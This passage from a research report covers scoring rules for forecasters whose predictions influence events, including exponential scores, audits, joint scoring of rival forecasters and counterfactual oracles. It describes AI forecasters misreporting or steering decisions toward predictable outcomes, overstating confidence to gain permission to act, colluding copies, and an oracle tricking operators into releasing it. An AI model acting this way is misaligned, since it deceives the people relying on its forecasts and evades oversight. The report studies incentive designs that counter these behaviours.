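For a best forecast between 0 and 1, the error is the slope of the influence times |g(p)| / g′(p), the steepness of the curve divided by its bend. Oesterheld and colleagues make this ratio small everywhere by using an exponential curve:

G(p) = e^(Kp) / K.

The function e^(Kp)/K has slope e^(Kp) and second derivative K e^(Kp), so the ratio of the slope to the second derivative is 1/K for every forecast p. If the slope of the influence function never exceeds L, the error is at most L/K. An evaluator who will accept an error of ε therefore sets K = L/ε. The forecaster receives e^(Kp)(1/K + 1 − p) if the event happens and e^(Kp)(1/K − p) if it doesn't.

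The error is 0.25/K for the ticket site, whose influence strength is 0.25. The last column of the table compares the penalty for the same misreport at true probabilities of 90% and 10%. The two penalties are equal under the Brier score.

| K | Published forecast | True probability | Error in points | Cost of a misreport at 90%, relative to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86.7% | 81.7% | 5.0 | 55 times |
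| 10 | 83.3% | 80.8% | 2.5 | about 3,000 times |
| 25 | 81.3% | 80.3% | 1.0 | about 485 million times |

Suppose the evaluator wants an error of at most one point and scales the payments so that a certain misreport costs $1,000 when the true probability is 90%. The same misreport costs only about 0.0002 cents when the true probability is 10%, so a human forecaster would have no reason to take care over unlikely events. Oesterheld and colleagues expect a similar problem with AI, since a model trained on such a score may predict much worse where the stakes are low.

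A symmetric curve that is lowest at 50% and rises exponentially towards 0% and 100% helps somewhat. With K at 25, the site's error is still about one point, but a small misreport at 90% is penalised only about 11,000 times as heavily as one at 50%.

No proper score avoids the problem entirely. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if a score keeps the error below ε for every influence function of a given maximum slope, the ratio between its highest and lowest stakes grows exponentially with 1/ε. Their proof uses forecasts that partly defeat themselves, so that publishing a lower number makes the event more likely. A forecaster that gains when the event is more likely is then tempted to understate its probability. To prevent this, the slope g has to grow by at least a fixed fraction over every short stretch of probabilities, and this growth compounds. Halving the permitted error halves the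 length of each stretch, which doubles the number of stretches and roughly squares the ratio between the highest and lowest stakes. The exponential growth occurs even if the evaluator only cares about probabilities between 25% and 75%.

The exponential score also strengthens the AI's preference among fixed points. In the bank example with K at 25, an honest forecast of 90% scores about 485 million times as high as an honest forecast of 10%. The AI does best by publishing about 94%, which makes a run about 92.5% likely. Reversing the curve would make the AI favor the lowest fixed point just as strongly, and the symmetric version would leave it indifferent between 10% and 90%, as the Brier score did. An evaluator who used an exponential score for the bank would therefore have to know which outcome was better, although the score is only meant to keep reports honest.

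The evaluator must also know an upper limit on the slope of the influence. A moderate mistake about this limit does limited damage, because the largest possible error grows in proportion to the slope. If the influence is twice as strong as the evaluator assumed, a one-point limit on the error becomes two points. But if people respond abruptly, as when policy makers impose social distancing once a forecast passes one half, the slope has no upper limit and the guarantee no longer holds.

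### Three or more outcomes

With three outcomes, the possible forecasts fill a triangle, and the curve G becomes a bowl-shaped surface above it. To keep the error small by the same method, the surface would have to bend sharply relative to its steepness in every direction, including along contour lines, where its height is constant.

A simple picture, separate from Oesterheld and colleagues' proof, shows why this is impossible. The ratio of bend to steepness along a contour is the contour's curvature. For the error to be very small, every contour through the middle of the triangle would have to curve so tightly that it closed into a tiny loop containing all the lower points. But if two points in the middle are far apart, the lower one is too far away to lie inside the loop through the higher one.

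Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no other proper score succeeds either. When influence is weak, the smallest error bound that any score can guarantee is at least proportional to the influence. The Brier score already has a bound proportional to influence. With three outcomes, the distance between the published and true probabilities is at most about 0.82 times the maximum slope. A redesigned score could lower that multiple, but not below some fixed positive number.

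### Audits

An evaluator can also make false reports expensive by checking them directly. Under Chan's combination of a fixed salary k and audits, the expected reward is

k − c × D(p, p₀),

where p is the report, p₀ is the event's probability before the forecaster publishes anything, and c is the fine for failing an audit. D is the chance of failing, which is zero for p = p₀ and grows with the distance between them. The squared difference is one example.

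The outcome doesn't appear in this reward, so the forecaster has no reason to make events more certain, and the auditor doesn't need to know how people respond to forecasts. But the auditor does need to know the chance p₀. If the auditor believes p₀ was 85% when it was 80%, the forecaster does best by reporting 85%.

Chan considers two models of influence. In the first, called drift, the probability moves part of the way towards the forecast, as in the concert example. A report of p₀ is then a fixed point, so it remains true after publication. In the second, called reversion, extreme forecasts pull the probability towards an even chance:

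f(p) = 0.5ψ + (1 − ψ)p₀, where ψ = 4(p − 0.5)².

A report of p₀ is usually false in this model. If p₀ is 80%, publishing 80% lowers the true chance to about 69%. The only forecast that would be true once published is about 73%, but the audit would penalize it and reward the misleading 80%. To avoid this, the auditor would have to compare the report with the probability after publication.

Audits that supplement the Brier score have to be severe. Chan's formula for the best report implies that the ticket site would publish 81% if the expected fine were seven times the square of its exaggeration. If the chance of failing an audit equals that square, the fine must be seven times the largest possible Brier loss. A site that exaggerated by one percentage point would still fail only one audit in 10,000.

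### Scores that reward only desirable steering

A forecaster who reports accurately can still change events by other means. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) gives the example of a company that runs an internal prediction market on whether a product will be released successfully. An employee who bets on failure has a reason to sabotage the release. Similarly, a market on terrorist attacks could encourage terrorism.

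A scoring scheme is principal-aligned if it never gives a forecaster a reason to do something that makes the evaluator, or principal, worse off. A forecaster who honestly reports the probability q of a yes-or-no event has an expected score of G(q). If the evaluator wants the event to happen, the curve G must therefore never fall as q rises.

The Brier score fails this test because an honest forecaster's expected reward falls as the probability of success rises from 0 to 50%. Suppose a product has a 70% chance of a successful release. An employee who forecasts honestly expects a Brier reward of −0.21, but one who ruins the product and forecasts 0% gets 0. A one-point bonus for a successful release raises the honest employee's expected reward to 0.49 and leaves the saboteur's at 0.

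Under the Brier score, the smallest bonus that deters every kind of sabotage is one point, as it was for language models that could answer wrongly on purpose. A smaller bonus is enough if the forecaster's power is limited. For example, 0.2 would be enough if the employee could not lower the chance of success below 40%. Shi and colleagues also analyze restrictions on what forecasters can do and cases where the principal's preferences are uncertain.

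If the evaluator is wrong about which outcome is better, the bonus rewards the forecaster for steering toward the worse one. An evaluator who might turn out to prefer either outcome cannot use such a score, because the curve could neither rise nor fall, and a score with a flat curve is not strictly proper.

The bonus can also make reports less honest. Oesterheld and colleagues note that the forecasters in Shi and colleagues' model act after making a prediction and don't influence events through the prediction itself. The ticket site's forecasts do influence events. With a one-point bonus for each sell-out, the site publishes 100%, compared with 95% under the Brier score alone, because exaggerating now also raises its chance of the bonus. If the evaluator preferred unsold seats and gave the bonus for those instead, the site would publish 70% when the true chance was 77.5%.

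Paying several forecasters this way is expensive. Many prediction markets pay each trader the score of the new forecast minus the score of the one before it, so the evaluator's total payment is the last score minus the first, however many traders take part. But a bonus for a successful release appears in both scores and cancels out. If the previous trader said 90%, the next one can sabotage the product, forecast 0% and gain 0.81. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to pay every trader a separate bonus. Shi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any principal-aligned scheme costs more than an unrestricted one by a factor proportional to the number of forecasters.

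### Paying the forecaster what the decision-maker gains

*Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013) points out that the evaluator in Shi and colleagues' model only observes what happens and pays the forecaster. Often somebody also uses the forecasts to choose an action. In that case, the evaluator can use the utility score, paying the forecaster whatever the decision-maker gains or a fixed share of it.

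Suppose a promoter asks a forecaster for the chance of selling out each of two halls, then books the one with the higher expected gain. The large hall has a 50% chance of selling out, which would be worth 1 to the promoter. The small hall is certain to sell out, which would be worth 0.45. Failing to sell out is worth nothing in either hall. The promoter should book the large hall, which has an expected gain of 0.50. Under the Brier score, the forecaster would prefer the small hall because its outcome is certain, and can get it booked by reporting a 40% chance for the large hall, which lowers that hall's apparent expected gain to 0.40. Under the utility score, the forecaster shares the promoter's preference and has no reason to misreport the chance.

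Boeken and colleagues prove that an honest forecast always gets the highest expected utility score if the decision-maker chooses the action that looks best according to the forecasts and the outcome of each action doesn't depend on what the forecaster said. But other forecasts may score equally well. For example, giving the large hall a 50%, 70% or 100% chance leads to the same booking and the same payment.

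Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, show how much an evaluator can learn from a forecaster without distorting the choice of action. Suppose the best action leads to one of ten equally likely outcomes, while a bad action leads to a single bad outcome for certain. Under their version of the Brier score, an honest forecaster scores higher by recommending the bad action, which earns 1, than the best action, which earns 0.1. They prove that a scoring rule that gives the right incentives whatever the forecaster believes can strictly reward honesty only about the decision-maker's expected gain from the chosen action.

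The evaluator can learn that expected gain by selling the forecaster shares in the project at rising prices. The forecaster keeps buying until the price exceeds what it expects a share to pay, so the amount it buys reveals its estimate. If the price starts at 0 and rises to 1 over one full share, the forecaster buys half a share in the large hall for 0.125 and expects it to pay 0.25. Its expected profit is 0.125, compared with about 0.10 for the small hall, so it still recommends the large one. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that when there are several experts, none should be able to sell shares short, because a short seller profits when the project goes badly.

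### A small proper score within the utility gap

Boeken and colleagues avoid this limit by assuming that the evaluator knows a lower bound, Δ, on the gap in expected gain between any two actions. As in the earlier case of actions A and B, the evaluator adds a strictly proper score for the chosen action to the utility score. The added score can vary by at most Δ.

The gap between the promoter's two halls is 0.05. The table shows the forecaster's expected payment with an added Brier reward that ranges from 0 to w.

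| Maximum added reward w | Large hall chosen | Small hall chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.530 | 0.490 |
| 0.30 | 0.725 | 0.750 |

An evaluator who wrongly believed that the gap was more than 0.3 might choose the second row. The forecaster would then get the small hall chosen, and the promoter would lose 0.05. The promoter can never lose more than w from this kind of mistake, because the forecaster accepts a smaller gain for the promoter only if the added reward makes up for it.

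A small w also gives the forecaster little reason to be accurate. With w at 0.04, reporting a 60% chance for the large hall instead of 50% worsens the forecaster's expected score by only 0.0004. When two actions are almost equally good, the safe weight is close to zero. The forecaster still has a reason to gather any information that might change the promoter's choice, because it shares in the improvement.

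The second condition, that the forecast affects the outcome only through the chosen action, is harder to check, and Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that it may be difficult to justify in practice. Suppose the promoter has already booked a hall and the ticket site publishes its forecast to fans, as in the original example. If the site receives one point for a sell-out plus a Brier reward, it publishes 100% unless the Brier reward is weighted above 5. The promoter benefits from the extra sales, but fans see a forecast of 100% when the true chance is 85%.

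The evaluator must also be able to state and measure what the decision-maker values. If the recorded gain includes ticket sales but leaves out refunds, the forecaster is rewarded even for sales that are later refunded. The utility score also gives an AI forecaster a reason to prefer some outcomes over others, whereas Oesterheld and colleagues would ideally want an oracle that doesn't consider how to influence the world at all.

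### Forecasters with a stake in the decision

All these payments are designed for a forecaster who cares only about what the evaluator pays. An expert may also benefit from the decision itself, as when a consultant expects further work if a project goes ahead. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes a payment that offsets this benefit, so that the payment and the benefit together form a proper score. The evaluator has to know how much each decision is worth to the expert, since otherwise it cannot in general guarantee honest reports.

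*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) studies a similar conflict in the oversight of AI systems, where a model's stated confidence is scored and also determines whether the model may act. Suppose a model receives a Brier reward, plus permission to act, worth another 0.04, if it states a confidence of at least 80%. Overstating its confidence by up to 20 points lowers its expected Brier reward by at most 0.04, so a model whose estimated chance of success is between 60% and 80% does best by stating 80%.

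Because the distortion is predictable, an evaluator who wants to approve every model with at least a 60% chance can set the bar at 80%. The evaluator then approves the same models as it would with honest reports and a 60% bar, although many stated confidences are false. If permission is actually worth 0.09, models with only a 50% chance also pass.

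## Scoring two forecasters against each other

Most of the redesigned scores work only if the evaluator knows something extra, such as which outcome is better or how strongly people respond to forecasts. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) uses a second forecaster instead. Each forecaster receives its own score minus the other's. If one makes the outcome easier to predict, the other's score should improve too, so the gain should cancel out.

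With more than two forecasters, each receives its own score minus the average of the others' scores, so these net scores always add up to zero. The examples below use the Brier score, but any strictly proper score that treats the outcomes alike would also work. The figures are original to this report unless a source is named.

### Two forecasts for a hospital

Hudson gives the example of an intensive care unit that assigns extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. A forecaster that publishes a single number scores best by saying exactly 70%. This is just low enough for the hospital to withhold the extra care, which leaves the patient's risk at 90%.

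The hospital could ask for a conditional forecast, with one probability for each action, but a single forecaster would still have a reason to lie. If it honestly reports a 20% risk with care and 90% without, the hospital gives the care and the expected Brier loss is 0.16. If it instead says that care would raise the risk to 95%, the hospital withholds care and the expected loss is only 0.09. No patient then gets the care, so the false forecast is never tested.

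Suppose the hospital asks two forecasters and pays them according to the joint score. The hospital relies on the more favorable forecast for each action, then takes the action with the lower predicted risk.

| First forecaster (with care / without) | Second forecaster (with care / without) | Hospital's choice | First's expected score | Second's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% / 90% | 20% / 90% | Care | 0 | 0 |
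| 95% / 90% | 20% / 90% | Care | −0.56 | 0.56 |
| 20% / 10% | 20% / 90% | No care | −0.64 | 0.64 |
| 95% / 90% | 95% / 90% | No care | 0 | 0 |

A forecaster that lies alone loses, whether it makes the better action look worse or the worse action look better. If both tell the same lie, as in the last row, both score zero, but either could gain 0.56 by switching to the truth. The hospital would then believe the more favorable forecast and give the care, and the other forecaster would be penalized for its lie.

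Hudson proves this for any number of actions and outcomes, assuming all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning no forecaster can do better by changing its own report. In every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the action it would choose if it knew the true probabilities, and the forecasts for that action are honest.

In the proof for two forecasters, either can score zero by copying the other. Their scores add up to zero, so each must expect exactly zero in equilibrium. If a forecast made a worse action look better than the best one, at least one forecaster could report honestly on that action without changing the choice, and would score above zero on average. If a forecast made the best action look worse than it is, the other forecaster could report honestly on it, get it chosen and score above zero on average. So neither kind of false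 forecast can occur in equilibrium.

If a decision-maker doesn't want to ignore the less favorable forecasts, it can usually average all the forecasts when there are two forecasters. With more forecasters, a shared mistake can persist. Suppose a dozen forecasters all put the risk of death at 100% with care and 90% without it. If one changed its forecasts to 0% with care and 100% without, the averages would be about 92% and 91%, and the hospital would still withhold care. In an earlier version of the paper, *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), Hudson proves that averaging works for larger groups if the forecasters can coordinate, because the others can then expose a lie together. Averaging also works if the decision-maker occasionally leaves out a randomly chosen forecaster.

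The theorem gives a weaker guarantee about the actions not taken. In the hospital example, both forecasters could put the risk without care anywhere between 20% and 100%, and neither would gain by correcting it. The limits are tighter when the actions are almost equally good. If the true risk without care were 25%, a forecaster could get that option chosen by saying just under 20%, an error of about five points. It would then beat a rival that had said more than 30%, so in equilibrium the forecast must lie between 20% and 30%.

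Hudson also proves that any symmetric score that always leads to the best action must be the forecaster's own score minus the average of its rivals' scores, apart from an added term that depends only on the rivals' reports. A symmetric score doesn't require the evaluator to say which outcomes are good. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident. The theorem doesn't apply to the utility score, which equals the decision-maker's gain, because that score isn't symmetric. Boeken and colleagues, whose impossibility theorem concerns a single forecaster, describe Hudson's competition as a notable solution.

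### The rival as a reference forecast

The joint score is a skill score in which the reference is another forecaster. A fixed reference removes outcome uncertainty from the expected score, but the forecaster can still gain by making the reference wrong. This is harder to do when the reference is a rival who knows how people will respond to a forecast.

Suppose two ticket sites forecast the same concert and fans respond to the average of their forecasts. As before, the fixed point is 80% and the influence strength is 0.25. The second site honestly forecasts 80%.

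| First site's forecast | True probability | First site's Brier loss | Second site's Brier loss | First site's joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0.1600 | 0.1600 | 0 |
| 84% | 80.5% | 0.1582 | 0.1570 | −0.0012 |
| 90% | 81.25% | 0.1600 | 0.1525 | −0.0075 |
| 100% | 82.5% | 0.1750 | 0.1450 | −0.0300 |

The first site's forecast of 84% makes a sell-out more likely and improves the site's own Brier score. It improves the rival site's score by more, because the rival gets the same benefit from a more predictable concert but did not exaggerate its forecast.

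The result holds for any influence strength below 1. Let the two forecasts be p and r, let m be their average, and let the true probability be q = c + α(m − c), where c is the fixed point. The first site's expected score is

(r − q)² − (p − q)² = 2(p − r)(q − m).

Since q − m = (1 − α)(c − m), this equals

(1 − α)[(r − c)² − (p − c)²].

The first site controls only p, so if α is below 1, it does best by publishing c, whatever its rival publishes. This includes negative values of α, so honest forecasts remain the sites' best choice when forecasts are partly self-defeating.

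If one site exaggerates by ten points, the published average rises by five and the true probability rises by less than five, so the true probability stays closer to the honest rival's forecast. This depends on publishing the average. If fans saw only the first site's forecast, an influence strength above one half would move the true probability more than halfway towards the exaggerated forecast, and the scoring would again reward lying, as it did against a fixed reference of 80%.

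An evaluator who wants to publish a single forecast can avoid this by showing it to the rival before the rival answers in private. The rival then does best by reporting q, the probability that results from publication. Its expected Brier loss is q(1 − q), so the first site's expected joint score is

−(p − q)².

This is the divergence with its sign reversed. Estimating the divergence without a rival took at least two independent outcomes with the same probability, but here one concert is enough, because the rival's forecast supplies the missing information about q. The rival doesn't have to be perfect. If its forecast is always five points too high, it adds the same 0.0025 to the first site's score whatever the first site publishes. But if the rival always forecasts 50%, the first site has the same incentives as under the Brier score.

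In the bank example, a private rival leaves the forecaster indifferent between the fixed points of 10%, 60% and 90%, as the divergence did. With a published average, the result depends on how depositors respond. Suppose publishing a figure between 10% and 60% makes the true chance of a run lower than that figure, and publishing one between 60% and 90% makes it higher. If both forecasters say 90%, either can gain by switching to 0%, because the average falls to 45% and the true chance falls below that. If both say 10%, neither can pull the average above 55%, so neither gains by switching. The only equilibrium is an honest 10%, but this depends on where the tipping point happens to be. If it were 40% instead of 60%, the only equilibrium would be an honest 90%.

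### Random choices and long lists of actions

A decision-maker may need accurate forecasts even for actions it doesn't take. For example, a developer might train an AI system on the predicted results of its proposals, because the developer can carry out only one of them. Dishonest forecasts would then train the system to propose actions whose results are easy to predict.

Hudson shows that some randomness in the choice can solve this. The forecasters then report honestly on every action that has a positive chance of being chosen, and the decision-maker chooses with the same probabilities as it would if it knew the truth. A promoter could book its second-choice hall one time in a hundred and still never book a hall it expected to be a disaster. With a single forecaster, every action would need some chance of being chosen, however bad it looked.

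The rule for randomizing has to meet three conditions. A better forecast for an action must not rule that action out, and a worse forecast for an action must not rule out a different one. Once an action is ruled out, further changes to its forecast must not affect the choice among the others.

Hudson also considers a rule that picks an action the forecasters disagree about, if there is one. Under this rule, all the forecasts must be honest in equilibrium. But with even slight noise in the forecasts, the choice of action has no relation to what the decision-maker wants.

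The decision-maker also has to describe the actions in enough detail. If a diner asks only which restaurant to choose, a forecaster could still influence the choice of meal by predicting that the diner won't enjoy it. Detailed descriptions make the list of actions long, but the decision-maker can search it by repeatedly dividing it in half and asking for forecasts about each half. For 1,024 actions, this takes ten comparisons. Hudson proves that the forecasters remain honest throughout, even though early forecasts affect later ones.

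### Training experiments

Hudson tested the joint score in a small simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. The simulated decision-maker had random preferences and was more likely to choose actions with better forecasts. Hudson used the logarithmic score to train other networks to forecast the outcomes. The training deliberately accounted for how each forecast changed the decision, so that the networks could learn to manipulate it.

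One version of the joint score compared a network with a frozen copy of itself. Another scored two slightly different forecasts from the same network against each other. The forecasts differed because of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network.

Without the joint score, the networks became the most accurate about whichever action the decision-maker chose, because they steered it towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision-maker's gain stopped growing at that point. Accuracy and gain both kept rising under both versions of the joint score. The differences from ordinary training were statistically significant, but Hudson plots them as curves without stating their size.

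Manipulation reinforced itself during ordinary training. The worse a network's forecast for an action, the more its score rose when it steered the decision-maker away from that action, and the less training pushed it to improve the forecast.

A second experiment started with networks that had already learned to manipulate. Hudson compared the two joint scores with a method that only removed the incentive to manipulate, by ignoring the forecasts' effect on the decision during training.

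| Training method | How fast manipulation faded | Final accuracy and gain to the decision-maker |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive removed | Slower | Lower |
| Joint score, frozen copy | About the same as with the incentive removed | About the same as with the incentive removed |
| Joint score, two dropout forecasts | Fastest | Highest |

The advantage of the dropout version over removing the incentive was statistically significant, but its advantage over the frozen copy was not.

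The frozen copy should have much the same effect as removing the incentive. A network and its copy get the same score whichever action the decision-maker takes, so the difference is always zero and the network gains nothing by steering the choice. The dropout forecasts differ slightly, so the more accurate one gains if the decision-maker chooses an action the other has misjudged. Hudson suggests this helps training correct old errors. The earlier version of the paper suggested a different explanation, that the decision-maker tried a wider range of actions, so the cause remains uncertain.

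Removing the incentive is simpler when a developer controls exactly how training works. Hudson argues for the joint score because manipulation could also arise in other ways. A model might search for the forecast with the best expected score, or a developer might keep the models that score best in use. The joint score is meant to prevent manipulation from improving a forecaster's score in those cases too, but the experiments tested only gradient-based training.

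The simulation was also an easier case than the main theorem because the decision-maker gave every action some chance of being chosen, so any false forecast could eventually be tested. The results changed little when Hudson restricted the choice to actions with above-median value, averaged the forecasts or used the Brier score.

### When one forecaster knows more

The theorem assumes that the forecasters have the same information. If they don't, a forecaster can gain by steering the decision towards actions its rival understands badly.

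Suppose the hospital is choosing between two treatments. Both forecasters know that the first leaves a 20% risk of death. The second leaves a 30% risk, but only one forecaster knows this, and the other honestly reports 60%. If the hospital uses the first treatment, both forecasters score zero. The better-informed forecaster can get the hospital to choose the second by reporting a risk just under 20%. It then loses 0.01 for its own error and gains 0.09 from its rival's, for a net score of 0.08. Patients face a 30% risk of death instead of 20% because one forecaster wanted to be scored on a question that the other would get wrong.

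In a project update on Manifund, a website for funding research, Hudson reported working extensively on this problem and considered a solution unlikely without unrealistic assumptions. Hudson thought the problem less urgent if both forecasts come from one model, and found that different information had no effect in the simulation. But two dropout forecasts from one network differ mainly by chance, so they are a much milder test than forecasts from a rival with a lasting blind spot.

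Unequal information matters even more if a forecaster can influence events in secret. Suppose two ticket sites both expect an 80% chance of a sell-out, and one secretly withholds some tickets so the concert can't sell out. It forecasts 0%, its rival forecasts 80%, and the saboteur gains 0.64. Under the Brier score alone, it would have gained only 0.16. The joint score removes the incentive to steer events through the forecast itself, but it rewards secret steering that the rival doesn't anticipate, much as the Paris temperature bets did.

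### Copies of one model and outside interests

Two copies of a model have the same information, but if they always give identical forecasts, both score zero whatever they forecast. A copy still does best by being honest if it treats the other copy's forecast as fixed, but it has no incentive to be honest if it assumes that forecast will always match its own. Both copies could then claim that extra care raises a patient's risk to 95% without lowering their scores.

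Two forecasters can't raise their combined score by colluding, because it is always zero. They could still collude for some other benefit, and even a small one would be enough for two copies of the same forecaster that are indifferent between lying and honesty.

An outside interest can also tempt a forecaster acting alone. Suppose the hospital pays $1,000 for each point of joint score, and one forecaster benefits if patients don't get the extra care. If its rival is honest, this forecaster can prevent the care only by saying that the risk without care is below 20%. If the true risk is 90%, that lie costs at least $490, so a smaller benefit wouldn't tempt the forecaster. But if the true risk were 25%, the lie would cost only about $2.50. Outside interests are therefore most likely to tempt a forecaster when the choice is close, although a wrong choice then does less harm.

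Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, gives a general condition for paid advice. The joint score is one of several schemes that could supply the reward for honesty. Honest advice survives if

γ > D + 2Lε.

Here γ is how much more an adviser expects to earn by being honest than by lying, and D is its outside interest in the decision. L measures how strongly its payment depends on the recorded result, and ε measures how far its own report can change the record used to score it. Multiplying all payments by ten multiplies γ and L by ten but leaves D unchanged, so larger payments can outweigh an outside interest but can't make up for an adviser's influence over its own record. Della Penna leaves collusion as a separate problem.

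### The reward for gathering information

The joint score still rewards information in full, unlike a score for calibration alone, because a forecaster can't change its rival's score by learning more. The weather map still improves the rain forecaster's score by 0.16 per forecast, whether or not the rival has one.

But if both forecasters buy the map, their scores cancel. If it costs the equivalent of 0.03 per forecast, each ends up 0.03 worse off than if neither had bought it. Either would lose more by not buying it, so both keep paying as long as they take part. The evaluator therefore has to offer a fixed fee of at least 0.03 per forecast to stop them from leaving. The fee doesn't depend on the forecasts or the outcome, so it doesn't change their other incentives.

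## Hidden forecasts, random decisions and refitting

An evaluator can also keep the ordinary Brier score and cut the link between a forecast and the outcome used to score it. It can hide some forecasts from everyone who might react to them, ask for a separate forecast for each possible reaction, or fit forecasts to past outcomes as though nobody had influenced them. Calculations without a named source are new.

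### Forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a "counterfactual oracle", whose reward depends only on answers that nobody reads. A random draw after each answer determines whether anyone reads it. Usually the operators shut the oracle down with no reward and then read the answer. Occasionally they erase the answer unread, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and applies a proper scoring rule.

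Let ε be the chance of erasure and q₀ the event's probability when nobody reads the answer. The expected Brier loss is

ε[(p − q₀)² + q₀(1 − q₀)].

The forecast can't change q₀, so outcome uncertainty is a constant again and the best answer is p = q₀. As a worst case, Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that some answer would trick the operators into releasing the oracle, and that release would bring it the highest possible reward. Under their design that answer would earn nothing, because the shutdown comes before anyone reads it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same argument with a diagram in which the actual state of the world has no effect on the oracle's reward.

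The drawback is that q₀ is the probability when no forecast is published. Suppose the concert has a 70% chance of selling out if the ticket site publishes nothing. A site scored this way has no reason to exaggerate, so it publishes 70%. But when fans read that number, the true chance rises to 77.5%, which makes the forecast 7.5 percentage points too low. Under the Brier score, the site's forecast was 11.25 points too high. With linear influence, the error is (1 − α)(c − q₀), where c is the fixed point, and better forecasting can't reduce it.

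Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that learned to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the predictions were hidden, the companies earned 25, 24 and so on down to 0. When a prediction was published, the company earned 70% of its hidden-case profit plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that earned 6 in the hidden case therefore earned 7.8 after a published prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones. The only accurate public prediction for that company was 10.5, which the network could not learn because it trained only on hidden cases.

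In the bank example, the AI would no longer gain by frightening depositors. If a run has a 20% chance when the newspaper prints nothing, the AI forecasts 20%, and printing that number lowers the chance to about 16%.

### How often to withhold an answer

In theory any chance of erasure is enough, since ε multiplies the whole expected loss and doesn't change which answer is best. In practice a small ε weakens the incentive. The weather map that was worth 0.16 per forecast is now worth 0.16ε. A small ε also lowers the expected penalty for dishonesty, which matters if the forecaster cares about anything besides its score. The last column of the table assumes that each sell-out earns the ticket site a commission worth a hundredth of the largest Brier penalty.

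| Chance of withholding | Value of the weather map | Site's best forecast with the commission |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.08 | 70.1% |
| 10% | 0.016 | 71.1% |
| 1% | 0.0016 | 82.4% |

Dividing every payment by ε restores the original incentives, but when ε is 1%, the penalty for a single bad forecast could be 100 times as large. Scaling the payments also doesn't speed up learning. At that rate, an AI system that needs 1,000 scored answers would still have to answer about 100,000 questions.

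Withholding answers does the most harm when they are warnings. In the stylised Covid-19 example, a probability can be correct only if it is hidden. If policy makers do nothing without a forecast, hiding it makes the outbreak certain, so the oracle gives a probability of 100%. Policy makers who read this prevent the outbreak. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want this kind of self-defeating prediction. But to score the oracle, the evaluator must sometimes suppress the warning and let the outbreak happen. The same paper describes a variant in which answers are erased only in the model that the oracle plans with, so the operators can read every real answer. The answers then depend on how accurately the model describes a world where nobody reads them.

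Erasing the forecast can also fail in less obvious ways. If the ticket site erases one answer, then asks an identical copy of its forecaster and publishes the copy's answer, fans still react to a forecast. A forecaster that expects its copy to give the same answer faces the original problem again and does best by saying 95%. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore rule out asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. They also note that a forecast of whether a medical treatment works is useful only if somebody tries the treatment in the erased cases. Finally, fans who are used to seeing a number may take its absence as news, in which case the evaluator is measuring their reaction to the missing forecast.

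### A separate forecast for each response

A forecast of an epidemic changes the epidemic by changing what people do about it. A conditional forecast allows for this by giving a separate probability for each response. In the Covid-19 example, the forecast chance of an outbreak would be 100% without social distancing and 0% with it. Both probabilities are correct whatever policy makers decide, but a single unconditional probability could not be correct in both cases.

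Boeken and colleagues call an outcome "forecast-invariant" if its probability, given the response, doesn't depend on the forecast. Their first theorem shows when an evaluator can count on this. If the evaluator knows only which variables can affect which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only when conditioning on the response blocks every path from the forecast to the outcome.

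If the ticket site makes its forecasts conditional on first-day sales, but a high forecast also leads fans to buy a month later, then the forecast has a direct effect on later sales that first-day sales don't capture.

A hidden common cause creates the same problem. Suppose half of all bands are popular, and popular bands sell out 90% of the time and the others 50%, whatever their first-day sales. After a low forecast, only the popular bands have strong first-day sales, so 90% of concerts with strong sales sell out. After a high forecast, fans rush to buy tickets for every band, so strong sales are no longer a sign of popularity, and only 70% of concerts with strong sales sell out. The forecast has changed the conditional probability without changing any band's chance of selling out.

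### A false forecast that nobody tests

As in the hospital example, a single forecaster rewarded by the Brier score can gain from a false conditional forecast. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm described this problem in 2010, and Boeken and colleagues adapt their example. Action A succeeds half the time and action B a quarter of the time, and the decision-maker takes whichever has the higher forecast.

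| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Action taken | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | A | 0.25 |
| 20% | 25% | B | 0.19 |

The forecaster benefits from the lie because B is more predictable. The forecast for B is true, and nobody ever tries A, so the record contains no error.

A forecaster may also steer a decision toward the less predictable option if its knowledge earns more there. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager who will hire whichever of two developers is forecast as more likely to finish on time, and who pays experts for improving on the previous forecast. The current forecasts are 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B. An expert believes the true figures are 70% and 80%. If the manager hires B, the expert earns nothing because it has not improved B's forecast. If the expert reports 70% for A and falsely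 claims that B's chance is below 70%, the manager hires A, and the expert expects to earn 0.01 on the Brier scale for improving A's forecast from 60% to 70%.

Boeken and colleagues' impossibility theorem, which covers the Brier score, is stronger than these examples suggest. Even with forecast-invariance, people could still respond to forecasts in a way that makes the forecaster misreport even the action they choose.

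Suppose an easy-to-predict action has a 90% chance of success and a hard-to-predict one has a 50% chance. People take the hard action whenever the forecast for the easy one is within two percentage points of 90%, and the easy action otherwise. An honest forecaster expects a loss of 0.25, while one that reports 87% for the easy action expects 0.091. Nobody would respond to forecasts this way on purpose, but the theorem means that an evaluator needs either some knowledge of how people respond or a different kind of reward, such as a utility score, an estimate of the divergence or a comparison with a rival.

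### Random choice

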